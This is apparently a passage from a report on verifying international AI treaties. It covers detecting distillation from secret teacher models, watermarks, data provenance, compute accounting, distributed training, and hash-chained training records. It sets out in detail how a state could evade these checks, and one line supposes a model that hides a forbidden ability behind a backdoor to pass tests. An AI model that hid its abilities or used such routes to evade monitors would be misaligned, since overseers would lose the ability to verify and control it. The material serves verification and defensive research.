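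Weight-based lineage tests do not detect that a student model was trained on a secret model's output, as Thakur and Khoury found with distilled students. Shavit's chip snapshots would match the declared transcript, at least on the chips that trained the student.

The state would have to lie only about where the data came from, and only if it were required to say. The transcript that Choi and colleagues describe does not list who wrote each text, so the state would not need to lie under their protocol. Baker and colleagues include synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, among the known ways to fake a training record, but they are concerned with examples built to steer the weights so that a false training history appears to work, whereas in distillation the history is true.

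### Why synthetic data is not suspicious

Toner describes creating training data as one of the most common uses of distillation today. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to make such data for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. A model can rewrite web pages as clearer prose or as questions and answers, or it can write textbook-style material from scratch.

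According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for two training mixes of 10 and 20 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web text, and 800 billion were code. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a smaller dataset of 486 billion tokens, also made by rewriting web pages. *BeyondWeb* (2025) cites similar work by xAI and the developers of Kimi, and notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5.

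Later in training, developers routinely use reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes traces from the most advanced models as standard material for training smaller open ones.

A treaty that banned synthetic text would therefore forbid ordinary practice. A declaration that half of the data is synthetic would give an inspector no reason for alarm, so the Verifier needs to know which model wrote the synthetic text.

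### How much ability passes to the student

A small amount of text can teach a model a narrow skill. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models, called students, on about 1,000 solutions written by a larger model. They cut each solution off at 2,048 tokens, so each student saw at most about 2 million tokens of distinct text. The table gives each student's best result on MATH500, the harder of two sets of maths problems.

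| Student | Teacher | GSM8K, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-120B | 67.3% → 69.7% | 32.6% → 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-OSS-120B | 75.8% → 79.9% | 39.8% → 53.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 76.6% → 77.3% | 42.0% → 54.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% → 53.4% | 23.6% → 29.4% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of distillation, because Rawat and colleagues were studying how to detect it and kept only the 19 of 24 students that had improved. The students had also learned a good deal of maths in pretraining, and some of the gain may come from learning to set out their working. Still, 13 or 14 points is a large improvement from only 2 million tokens.

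Pretraining experiments give a better idea of how general ability passes from teacher to student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) paired a student of 1.7 billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 24 teachers. Larger and longer-trained teachers generally helped more, though not always, and even teachers weaker than the student could help. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a formula that predicts the student's error from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's error. For a student of fixed size and training, a better teacher helps up to a point, beyond which improving the teacher can make the student worse. A state's strongest secret model therefore might not produce the best student.

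In this kind of pretraining, the student learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities as well as from the text. This suits a state less well than training on text alone, because a declared dataset that contains probabilities obviously came from a model, while plain text could have had a different source.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* warns that anyone with access to a frontier model can use distillation to copy a substantial part of its ability at a fraction of the cost of training it. Toner, by contrast, argues that distillation can only be part of a larger training process, cannot copy a model in full, and is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones.

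Her evidence, though, is about companies that don't own the teacher model. She cites a report from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. A state that owns the teacher can't have its access cut off, and it can generate as much text as it likes, including the full reasoning that companies often hide from customers. It should therefore be able to transfer more than those companies did. But nobody has published a measurement of how much general ability passes from a frontier model to a student trained from scratch on its text.

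### What the text costs to generate

Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. (Many large models use only some of their weights at a time.) Suppose the teacher has 10¹¹ active parameters and writes 10¹² tokens. The total is

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ operations

If training the teacher took 10²⁶ operations, generating the text adds 0.2% to that. At the rate in Shavit's H100 example, generating the text would occupy 76 chips for a month. Chips tend to run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the real number of chips might be several times higher.

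Even generating 8 trillion tokens, as DatologyAI did, would take this teacher only 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.6% of the operations used to train it. Generating the 2 million tokens used to teach the small models maths would take a single chip hours at most.

Training the student takes more computation than generating its training text, at about six operations per active parameter for each token. A student the same size as the teacher would need 6 × 10²³ operations to train on the 10¹² tokens once. But the state declares that run, so it doesn't need to hide the chips used for it.

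The largest trace is therefore the teacher's training, which in this example took 500 times as much computation as the writing. Finding it means searching for undeclared compute. This search works less well if the treaty restricts data instead of compute, because the state could make a teacher by fine-tuning an existing model on a small amount of forbidden material. The teacher's training might then be as easy to hide as the writing.

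### Tests that compare a student with its teacher

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) describes a test for distillation that works only on image models. The tester needs the student's weights and must be able to send inputs to every possible teacher. The test generates inputs that the student responds to confidently, runs them through each candidate teacher, and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the student's. With 100 inputs, its two versions picked the right teacher out of four for 87% and 89% of small image classifiers. On a harder set of images, with three candidates, they were right 75% and 79% of the time. For ten public text-to-image models, one version was right every time once it had 50 inputs.

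The method becomes unreliable if the student learned mainly from other data. When matching the teacher made up less than half of the training objective, a student could look no more similar to its teacher than to an unrelated model. Shi and colleagues left language models to future work.

Rawat and colleagues took up language models in July 2026. They found that how well a student predicts a candidate's text says little on its own, since some text is easy for any model. Their test therefore needs an earlier version of the student, R, for comparison. For a text y that a candidate teacher wrote, the score is

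f = L(y, R) − L(y, S)

where L is the prediction error and S is the student. A high score means that between R and S the student became better at predicting this candidate's writing. In the controlled experiments, the true teacher scored highest among four candidates for all 19 students. In one experiment it was already identifiable after the student had trained on 32 examples.

Rawat and colleagues also tried seven public models whose makers had trained them on text from DeepSeek-R1. R1 ranked first among ten candidate teachers for all seven. It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher, so for that they required a clear lead over the runner-up on two sets of prompts. This stricter test flagged six of the seven models. When they removed R1 from the list, it flagged none.

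Zero is the right result for a company that wants to avoid false accusations. But a Verifier can't put a secret teacher on its list, and when R1 was missing from the list, all seven distilled models passed.

An unfamiliar teacher can also lead to a wrong accusation. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without any students of a given teacher, accuracy fell from 83% to 61%. When the true teacher was also missing from the list, the test identified the wrong model as the teacher in five of 19 cases. With only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the test could no longer identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models.

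Chen and Du (2026), in the preliminary study *Poster*, test whether a suspect model was distilled from a teacher model. They train one group of comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and another on reference answers alone, then check which group the suspect resembles. The test caught every distilled suspect at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but they tried it with only one teacher and one type of suspect. It also requires text from the teacher.

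This research aims to infer what a finished model was trained on. The Verifier of a declared run doesn't need to infer this, because it already has the training data and the earlier checkpoints. But it has no sample of the secret teacher model's writing to compare with the data.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

The teacher's owner can mark the text in advance to catch copying. A watermark uses a secret key to slightly favour certain word choices, and a student trained on enough of the text learns the same bias.

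Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use the key to pick a "green" half of the vocabulary, which changes with the preceding words. The teacher's owner nudges its model towards green words, especially ones that a student is likely to learn. To test a suspect, the owner measures how often it prefers green words in n different contexts. If that fraction is g, the p-value is at most

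p = exp(−2n(g − ½)²)

If a student model chooses green words 52% of the time over 10,000 contexts, the p-value is about 0.0003, so even a slight preference is good evidence if the test is long enough. On maths problems, Xu and colleagues lowered the typical p-value from 0.09 with an older watermark to 0.01, with teacher output of the same quality. The signal weakened as they mixed in more unmarked text.

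*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more sensitive test. The test converts the suspect's answers into the changes they would cause in a small reference model, then checks whether those changes match the owner's key better than 999 decoy keys. Across 1,200 student models trained on one teacher's output, with a watermark that depended on one preceding token, it caught 79% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, against 29% for the best earlier method. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the new test caught 45% and the earlier method about 1%.

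The test also has limits. If 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark, it did no better than chance. Students that had learned maths from the teacher mostly went undetected when Chang and colleagues tested them on computer code or ordinary conversation. Further training on clean reasoning text almost completely hid the signal in the students' answers. An older test that uses the student's weights and the original training text still detected the signal in most cases. A treaty Verifier would have both, but would also need the watermark key.

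Thieves who steal a model's weights can generate text without the usual watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a way to train a watermark into the weights of models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, by altering a few secretly chosen experts. The test detected about 92.5% of the marked models' text at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 79–81% of the text from student models distilled from them. To run the test, the owner needs its own copies of the model and a secret seed.

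None of this helps if the inspected state owns the teacher, because it has good reason to leave its secret model unmarked and to keep any key secret. The comparison tests fail too, because the state will not supply the teacher or admit that it exists.

Watermarks could still expose a state that uses someone else's model as its teacher. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. With Anthropic's help, a Verifier could look for that watermark in the declared data, which should be easier than finding a faint trace in the student model. But rewriting the text might remove the watermark. Rawat and colleagues do not know which model their test would identify if one model wrote the text and another rewrote it.

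### Tracing each text to its source

The Verifier cannot recognize the secret teacher's writing, so it could instead require the state to show where all the text came from. Baker and colleagues propose that Verifiers re-run random samples of a declared model's ordinary use, as well as samples of its training. The same check would work for synthetic data. For each text, the state would record which declared model wrote it, the prompt, and the random numbers used to choose the words. The Verifier would then pick some texts at random and regenerate them.

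Random sampling suits this problem better than it suits splicing, because the state has to use enough of the teacher's text to make a difference. If the teacher wrote 1% of the texts, tracing 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one of the teacher's:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

But the Verifier would almost certainly miss 1,000 texts hidden among a billion, with only a 0.03% chance of finding any. Texts that diluted would probably teach the student little. The same texts could have a large effect in a separate fine-tuning run, so the Verifier should sample each declared run separately.

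The state could get around this by declaring the teacher's text as human writing. For a web page, the Verifier could ask for an archived copy from before the teacher could have existed. Private material is harder to check. Toner lists human-written examples of important tasks as ordinary training data for frontier models, so a state could present the teacher's solutions as the work of hired experts. The Verifier might interview some of those experts or cap the amount of text without a verifiable source. Requiring every declared model to watermark its output would not prove that unmarked text was written by a person, because a secret model could also have produced it.

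A state could also have a declared model rewrite documents that the secret teacher wrote. The generation would replay correctly because the source document is part of the prompt. It would also look normal, since most of DatologyAI's synthetic text came from rewriting. The Verifier therefore has to trace the source documents as well as the rewritten versions.

The model that wrote the training text also needs a clean history. Otherwise a state could distil its secret model into one declared model, then use that model as an approved teacher for the next one. This requirement applies Jia and colleagues' chain of trust to data. The chain is much longer than in the original because a single training set may contain text from several models, each with its own training data.

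Nobody has tested such a scheme on a full training set. It would also need a reliable way to reproduce the generated text exactly, because if a small difference in arithmetic changes one word, the rest of the text may change too.

### Auditing the text and testing the model

The Verifier can also examine the text's content. This should work best when the treaty forbids a subject, such as the design of biological weapons, because a teacher has to write about the subject to pass on detailed knowledge of it. Automated searches inside the trusted cluster could cover the whole dataset, so they would not depend on drawing the right sample. They would be much less useful against a teacher whose advantage is general skill at reasoning or programming, because its text would consist of good solutions to ordinary problems, which every developer wants as training data.

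If the declared data contains correct answers to problems that none of the state's declared models can solve, that might be a clue to a secret model. The Verifier could ask how the problems were solved. An honest state might name human experts, or a model that succeeded after thousands of attempts, so the answers would justify further questions but not an accusation.

If a treaty forbids an ability, such as breaking into computer networks without help, any model that has it breaks the rule. Inspectors can therefore test the finished student without tracing where its abilities came from. The state can't remove the ability before the test without losing what it wanted from the teacher. But it could try to hide the ability behind a backdoor, so a test that doesn't find the ability is much weaker evidence than one that does.

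The same tests give weaker evidence under a treaty that limits only compute. Chan and colleagues' scaling-law comparison might flag the student model, but it would also flag an honest run that used well-made synthetic data from a permitted model, because developers use such data to get more out of each token.

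## Looking for the compute behind a secret run, 2025 to 2026

A state needs compute to train a secret model unless it steals one, so recent treaty designs pair replay with compute accounting. The Verifier adds up the work a state has declared and checks whether it accounts for all the computing the state's chips could have done.

The secret training might have taken place at a declared data centre under a false label, at a hidden data centre, or across many sites too small for the treaty to cover. It might also have finished before the treaty began.

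Baker and colleagues break verification down into four tasks. The Verifier must confirm that

1. the declared work took place as declared;
2. the declared models, data and code obey the rules;
3. the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
4. there are no other large data centres, or large scattered collections of chips.

If all four hold, no large violation can have occurred since the declarations began. But a cheater will exploit whichever task the Verifier does worst, so excellent replay doesn't make up for a poor search for hidden sites. A cheater could also split a secret run evenly between a known site and a hidden one, keeping each half below the threshold. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each task.

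They track chips because the other inputs to training are harder to follow. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and datasets take up almost no space.

### Six layers and a well-resourced opponent

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), they assume that any attempt to cheat comes from a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues go further and allow for a government that gets its chip designers, chip factories, cloud companies and AI developers to collude. That possibility rules out most ordinary computer security, which relies on trusting at least one of these parties.

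They propose six layers of verification against such an opponent. Each layer is a set of methods that could complete all four tasks on its own if it worked perfectly.

| Layer | What the Verifier relies on | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed records that the chips make of their own work | States could probably hack today's chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
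| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying by other states | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every form of evasion they considered, but they don't claim that the technical layers would work today. They expect that states could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Shavit's chip snapshots belong to the first layer, where failure would cost the most. If a flaw in the chips could not be repaired, replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

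The other three layers could start almost at once. They rely on large projects being hard to keep secret, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a state could use a much smaller, carefully vetted group, and the number of people it needs will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable these layers are.

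Scher and Thiergart similarly think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments want it enough to let inspectors into data centres. Most of the methods they review need years of development, but inspectors' access can often substitute for the missing technology.

### A declared site under a false label

A state may train its secret model in a data centre that inspectors already know about, and report the work as weather simulation or running a chatbot. The Verifier can count the chips and the hours they were switched on, but it can't easily tell how much computation they did, because AI workloads use from under 1% to about 90% of a chip's theoretical capacity.

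Baker and colleagues offer three ways around this. The simplest assumes that the state ran its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization means the share of peak capacity that goes into useful work. Suppose a state runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 50% utilization, the declared run would use about 5.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.6 million would be enough for a secret run of about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

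However, there may be no secret run. If the state's engineers achieved only 39% utilization, the declared run would have needed all 7.2 million chip-hours. The Verifier could just as easily miss a secret run. If the engineers achieved 60% while the Verifier assumed 50%, the state could perform 2 × 10²⁴ secret operations using chip-hours that the Verifier had attributed to the declared run. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the Verifier assume a utilization near the best achievable and help honest states reach it.

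Another approach is to estimate the work from power use. If P(t) is the power the chips draw at time t and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, the total is

N = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

The difficulty is e(t), which depends on the type of arithmetic, the amount of data the chips move, their clock speed and the weather. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips also repeat some operations during training to save memory, so the total number of operations overstates the number of useful ones.

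The remaining approach compares the detailed pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce. This might catch a state that has secretly improved its utilization, because the improvement could alter the pattern. But a state might be able to do its declared work in fewer chip-hours without changing the pattern.

Any of these checks can fail if the state exaggerates its declared work. It could report the same job twice, or submit code containing calculations that the chips never performed. The Verifier can look for duplicates and demand intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider the second trick harder to counter.

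False labels are easier to expose when the state claims the work isn't AI. The Verifier could replay part of a physics simulation from a saved checkpoint, or require the state to run it on ordinary processors. An AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulation would attract suspicion even without these checks. Classifying work as training or use isn't enough, because a model in use may be generating another model's training data.

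The margins of error matter more as states acquire more chips. A million H100s at 50% utilization perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a month. An accounting error of 1% could then conceal 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for extra obligations. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit agreements where a small undeclared fraction doesn't matter much. Sensors would be a poor way to enforce a ban on weapons data, which a state could break with far less compute.

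### Sampling the traffic

Network taps could give the Verifier better evidence than a power meter. In designs from 2026, a passive splitter copies the light in a data centre's fibre-optic cables. A simple device that cannot be reprogrammed hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the state keeps the traffic itself. The Verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the state must load the matching traffic into a secure computer on its own premises. The computer recomputes the work and reports a short verdict.

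The two sides can each supply their own devices and compare the outputs, so they don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. They jointly inspect only simple optical parts. Somebody still has to guard the equipment, and a determined state would try to route traffic around it. Baker and colleagues add that taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the Verifier's equipment has the key. Tapping every link between chips would also mean redesigning proprietary hardware that manufacturers build into the chips or right beside them.

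Secret training is easier to find at a site that is only allowed to run trained models, which is called inference. Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies heavily on such inference-only sites. Inference needs much less communication between racks of chips than training does, so Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining one. It would also wipe the racks' memory regularly and replay samples of the traffic.

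Scher and Thiergart had already favoured speed limits of this kind. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other, but their link to the outside is fast enough for text and too slow for the updates that training requires. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing technology and without seeing any of the state's code.

How much the limit would slow training is less certain. Suppose it is 10 megabytes a second for each rack. A full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that updates to Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, were compressed 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. If the uncompressed update used four bytes per weight, a similarly compressed update to the trillion-weight model would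 take about 46 minutes to send. A cheater who trained for five minutes between updates would be slowed only about tenfold.

Wiping memory should make this much harder, because each rack would lose any training progress made since the last wipe. The technique is immature. In an early test by Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

Replaying a random sample of computations can catch forbidden ones that other checks miss. Suppose a site sets aside 1% of its capacity for replay, and replaying a computation on the Verifier's chips takes ten times as much computing as the original run. The Verifier can then replay one computation in 1,000. A state that slips in 1,000 forbidden computations has about a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that slips in 3,000 has about a 5% chance. This is good protection if each computation is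 small, so the rules also have to limit the size of each computation.

Replay can confirm that a program ran without showing whether it was training a model. Plan A addresses this with a list of approved models and inference programs. In 2026, Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed another test, which limits the data and compute that may go into any one output. Answering a million-token prompt takes a fixed model and about two megabytes of input. A training step on a very large model also needs the current weights and the optimizer's running averages, which together can total 10 to 20 terabytes. To pass the step off as inference, a cheater would have to compress that data by a factor of several million.

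A list of approved models would also stop a state from using such a site to generate training text with a secret teacher model. Limits on data and compute alone would not prevent this, because generating text is ordinary inference.

Chips that escape monitoring limit how much these checks can achieve. The AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that a treaty might leave as little as 0.1% of the world's computing power unmonitored, the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval. Once the checks had slowed training at monitored sites a thousandfold, a cheater would do better to use the unmonitored chips. For every ten million H100s worldwide, 0.1% is 10,000, enough for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a month.

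### A hidden site

Rahman says that developers cannot hide the largest data centres, because the buildings are visible in satellite images and their power use shows up on the grid. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or disguise it as another kind of facility. The disagreement is partly about scale, because a secret run does not have to match the largest in the world to break a treaty.

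Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and then confirm its location until it is destroyed. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips during that time. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to track because inspectors have to find them first, and any they miss could equip a hidden site.

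Future chips could help by proving their location. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But a state that extracted the key could use another device to sign the replies, wherever the chip was. Older chips also mostly lack the firmware for this.

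Chips could also be designed to work only with a licence that the Verifier renews periodically. A hidden site would then be useless even if nobody found it. Baker and colleagues warn that this would let the Verifier switch off another state's computers, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Building a hidden site also creates witnesses. A state that chose an underwater data centre might need help from one of the few companies that have built them, and that company could employ a whistleblower or a spy.

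### Many small sites

Reporting rules apply only to clusters above a certain size, so a state could try to keep all of its clusters below it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this gap in MIRI's own 2025 draft treaty. The draft requires parties to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It also forbids linking small clusters for training, but an inspector who found one small cluster might be unable to prove it was part of a network.

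Rahman, also at MIRI, modelled what such a network could do. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, compresses the changes, and exchanges them with the other sites over the internet. The sites then combine the changes and continue. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the training. The model expresses this as

C_local = C × η and C_quality = C_local × χ

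where C is the computation the chips perform and η is the fraction left after the losses from working at a distance. The factor χ allows for the limited memory at each site, which forces the state to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal. C_quality is therefore the amount of computation that would produce an equally good model in one well-run data centre.

The results below assume an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second and runs of up to about two years.

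| C_local, in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | C_quality, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (limit in the draft treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

(The first run slightly overshoots its target.) The largest run in the table costs the state $3.8 billion and produces a model about as good as one trained in a single data centre with a fifth of the computation. The state could afford that, but Rahman's figures become less reliable as the networks grow. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is about half the draft treaty's limit but less than a hundredth of the largest run in the table. The estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments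 with at most 16 copies of a model. The first row is therefore fairly convincing, but the last is a long extrapolation that also assumes the state has tens of trillions of tokens of good data.

Two years is a long time to train one model, and at present it would make little sense, because a run that started later on better chips would overtake it. Rahman takes the longest sensible run to be

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

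where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed the three to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, it would be about two years. A successful treaty would thus make slow, inconspicuous training more attractive. A state that wanted the same model in six months would need at least four times as many chips.

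MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory. Fifty older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but three times as much memory, so they can hold a much larger model. The revised draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI said in April 2026 that the memory limit would nearly double the cheater's costs and require five times as many sites. A month later, Rahman estimated the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ operations, but a state could afford either increase.

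The extra sites are more useful for detection than the extra cost, because each one needs equipment, staff and maintenance. MIRI argues that a network would need tens of thousands of sites and could not stay secret. That doesn't fit well with Rahman's table, where 10²⁵ operations take 34 sites. Even with five times as many, a state might well find trustworthy staff for all 170.

Rahman's own ratings are more cautious, with no measure rated "high" against a state. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip registry with location checks "high" against companies and other private groups. Against states, whistleblower programmes rate "low", and the registry, the memory limit and short-notice inspections all rate "medium". Monitoring internet traffic rates "very low", because the sites can use less bandwidth than an average American household has and can disguise their traffic pattern. Rahman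 still expects the measures to work in combination, partly because an inspector who finds one site may find evidence of the others.

Some of these measures have precedents. Under New START, the United States and Russia each inspected the other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report AI chip smuggling. Such rewards are less likely to draw reports from people working on a secret project for a foreign government.

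### Before the treaty began

Compute accounting can start only when the Verifier has access to the chips. A state that trained its secret model the year before therefore has no unexplained chip-hours to hide. The model itself is a file that can fit on a single disk, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

MIRI's draft has the parties find and register existing chips when the treaty begins. Registration limits what a state can train afterwards but does not show what the chips did before. Old electricity bills, purchase records and job logs might show that a data centre had been running some workload, but the state wrote most of those records itself and had no reason to keep them complete.

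The treaty could require each party to declare all its existing large models, perhaps on the same closed list that names acceptable starting points for training. A state would be more willing to list a secret model if the treaty promised not to punish earlier training. The Verifier could then ask for tests of the listed models and compare later models with them.

But a state could leave its best model off the list. No measurement of the chips would expose the omission, so the Verifier would have to depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. These sources might do better here than elsewhere, since people who worked on the model before the treaty had less reason to expect it to become secret.

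The state would still have trouble using an unlisted model on a large scale if the treaty required a declared training history for every model used that way. Smaller uses are much harder to prevent. The 76 H100s that could generate a trillion tokens for a student model in a month would fit into about five unregistered clusters.

The state could also keep improving the model in secret. Rahman notes that the draft treaty bans fine-tuning above 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilization could perform that many in about five months, and the state would not have to register a cluster that small.

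An old model loses value as permitted models improve, at a rate that depends on the treaty. A treaty that slowed legal progress would preserve the lead of whoever had hidden a good model beforehand.

### Fault or fraud

Even a well-designed check will sometimes fail for an innocent reason. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, an engineer can mislabel a file, and a power sensor can drift. A cheating state can blame the same causes. If the Verifier accepts every such excuse, it will deter nobody, but if it treats every error as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

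Counting mismatches over time can help. If ordinary faults produce ten mismatches a day, the Verifier should see about 1,000 over 100 days, and if the faults are independent, the total will rarely be more than 100 away from that. If cheating added two mismatches a day, the total would be about 1,200. Ordinary faults would be very unlikely to produce that many, even though no single mismatch would prove cheating.

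This works only if both sides know the normal fault rate. They would have to measure it in trials before the treaty came into force, and a state that planned to cheat could run faulty equipment during the trials to inflate the measured rate. The Verifier would therefore need to investigate the causes of faults as well as count them. A cheater with time to prepare could also spread its forbidden work thinly enough to stay within the normal variation, though this would slow the run.

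Baker and colleagues suggest several responses to an ambiguous result. The Verifier first asks for an explanation, which arms treaties often handle through a standing commission of experts. It can then inspect the suspicious site more closely, and later request access that the treaty normally rules out, such as letting people read the state's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off the chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a state can't build up a large violation from many small doubtful ones.

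Each step requires an honest state to spend money, reveal secrets or lose computing time. A Verifier acting in bad faith could use a series of supposed anomalies to see a rival's code, and the rival would have good reason to refuse. That makes a refusal harder to interpret, but deterring a covert adversary depends on treating refusal as incriminating.

Inspectors who prove a violation may still not know who was responsible. A cloud company could blame its customer, and a government could blame the company. Baker and colleagues propose requiring companies and governments to report violations on their own chips or territory. Since they should notice a violation before a foreign inspector does, a failure to report it would suggest that they were involved. The failure would be weaker evidence against a government that could show its own monitoring was poor.

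## Chained training records and exact replay, 2026

Compute accounting is meant to detect secret runs outside the declared record. Other work from 2026 is meant to make the record harder to forge. The state commits to the record in small pieces during training, so it can't make up a false history afterwards. Replay also becomes more exact, so small forgeries no longer pass as hardware noise.

### A chain of four checkpoints

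A hash chain links commitments so that each one depends on all those before it. Suppose a run has four checkpoints, W₀ to W₃, and trains on data D₁, D₂ and D₃ between them. With H for the hash function and ∘ for joining end to end, the state computes

E₀ = H(W₀)

E₁ = H(E₀ ∘ D₁ ∘ W₁)

E₂ = H(E₁ ∘ D₂ ∘ W₂)

E₃ = H(E₂ ∘ D₃ ∘ W₃)

and sends each entry to the Verifier. The table uses made-up four-character hashes to show what happens if the state later replaces W₁.

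| Entry | Hash the Verifier holds | Hash after the state replaces W₁ |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| E₁ | a94b | 03d8 |
| E₂ | 5f20 | e6b1 |
| E₃ | c87d | 19fa |

The state hasn't touched W₂, W₃ or the data, but E₂ and E₃ still change because each includes the entry before it. A Verifier that kept only E₃ would know that something had changed. If it kept all four entries, it would also know that the change began at E₁.

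The chain therefore fixes the order of the checkpoints and prevents later rewriting. It does not show that training on D₁ turns W₀ into W₁, because the state can hash any files together. It also does not show where W₀ came from.

Even the protection against rewriting depends on when the entries arrive. If the state hands over the whole chain after training, it can first invent a false history, as Zhang and colleagues did, and revise it until it passes the Verifier's public tests. It needs to compute the hashes only after that, and hashing takes far less work than training. If the state has to send each entry to the Verifier as soon as the checkpoint exists, it has to fix the early entries before it produces the later ones.

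Delivering entries promptly still does not prove that the training took place at that time. A state that finished a run last year could release the run's entries now on a believable schedule. The Verifier can prevent this for the run as a whole by supplying the number that goes into the seed.

### An entry for every training step

Liu and Sharma designed Training Witnesses for machine-learning research, where few readers of a paper can afford to repeat its training run. A program running beside the training code builds a chain with an entry for every training step.

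1. Before the step, it records a short summary of the weights, called a sketch, along with hashes of the optimizer's running averages and of the batch.
2. After the step, it records the new sketch and a new hash of the running averages.
3. It hashes these commitments together with the previous entry and some secret data, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than a set rate, 0.01 in the main tests, it challenges the step.
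4. To check a challenged step, it restores the starting state and runs the step again. It then compares the sketch, all the optimizer's running averages and one randomly chosen weight with what the trainer reported.
5. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once, and derives the next key by hashing. Someone who stole the current key could not work backwards and re-sign earlier entries.

The trainer must commit to the result of each step before learning whether the program will challenge it. Each step has the same 1% chance of a challenge, whatever happened earlier. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar rule to fix the weakness in SciCheck's fixed number of draws.

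The sketch lets the program commit to billions of weights at every step without slowing training much. For each weight matrix W, it calculates

R = W · Q

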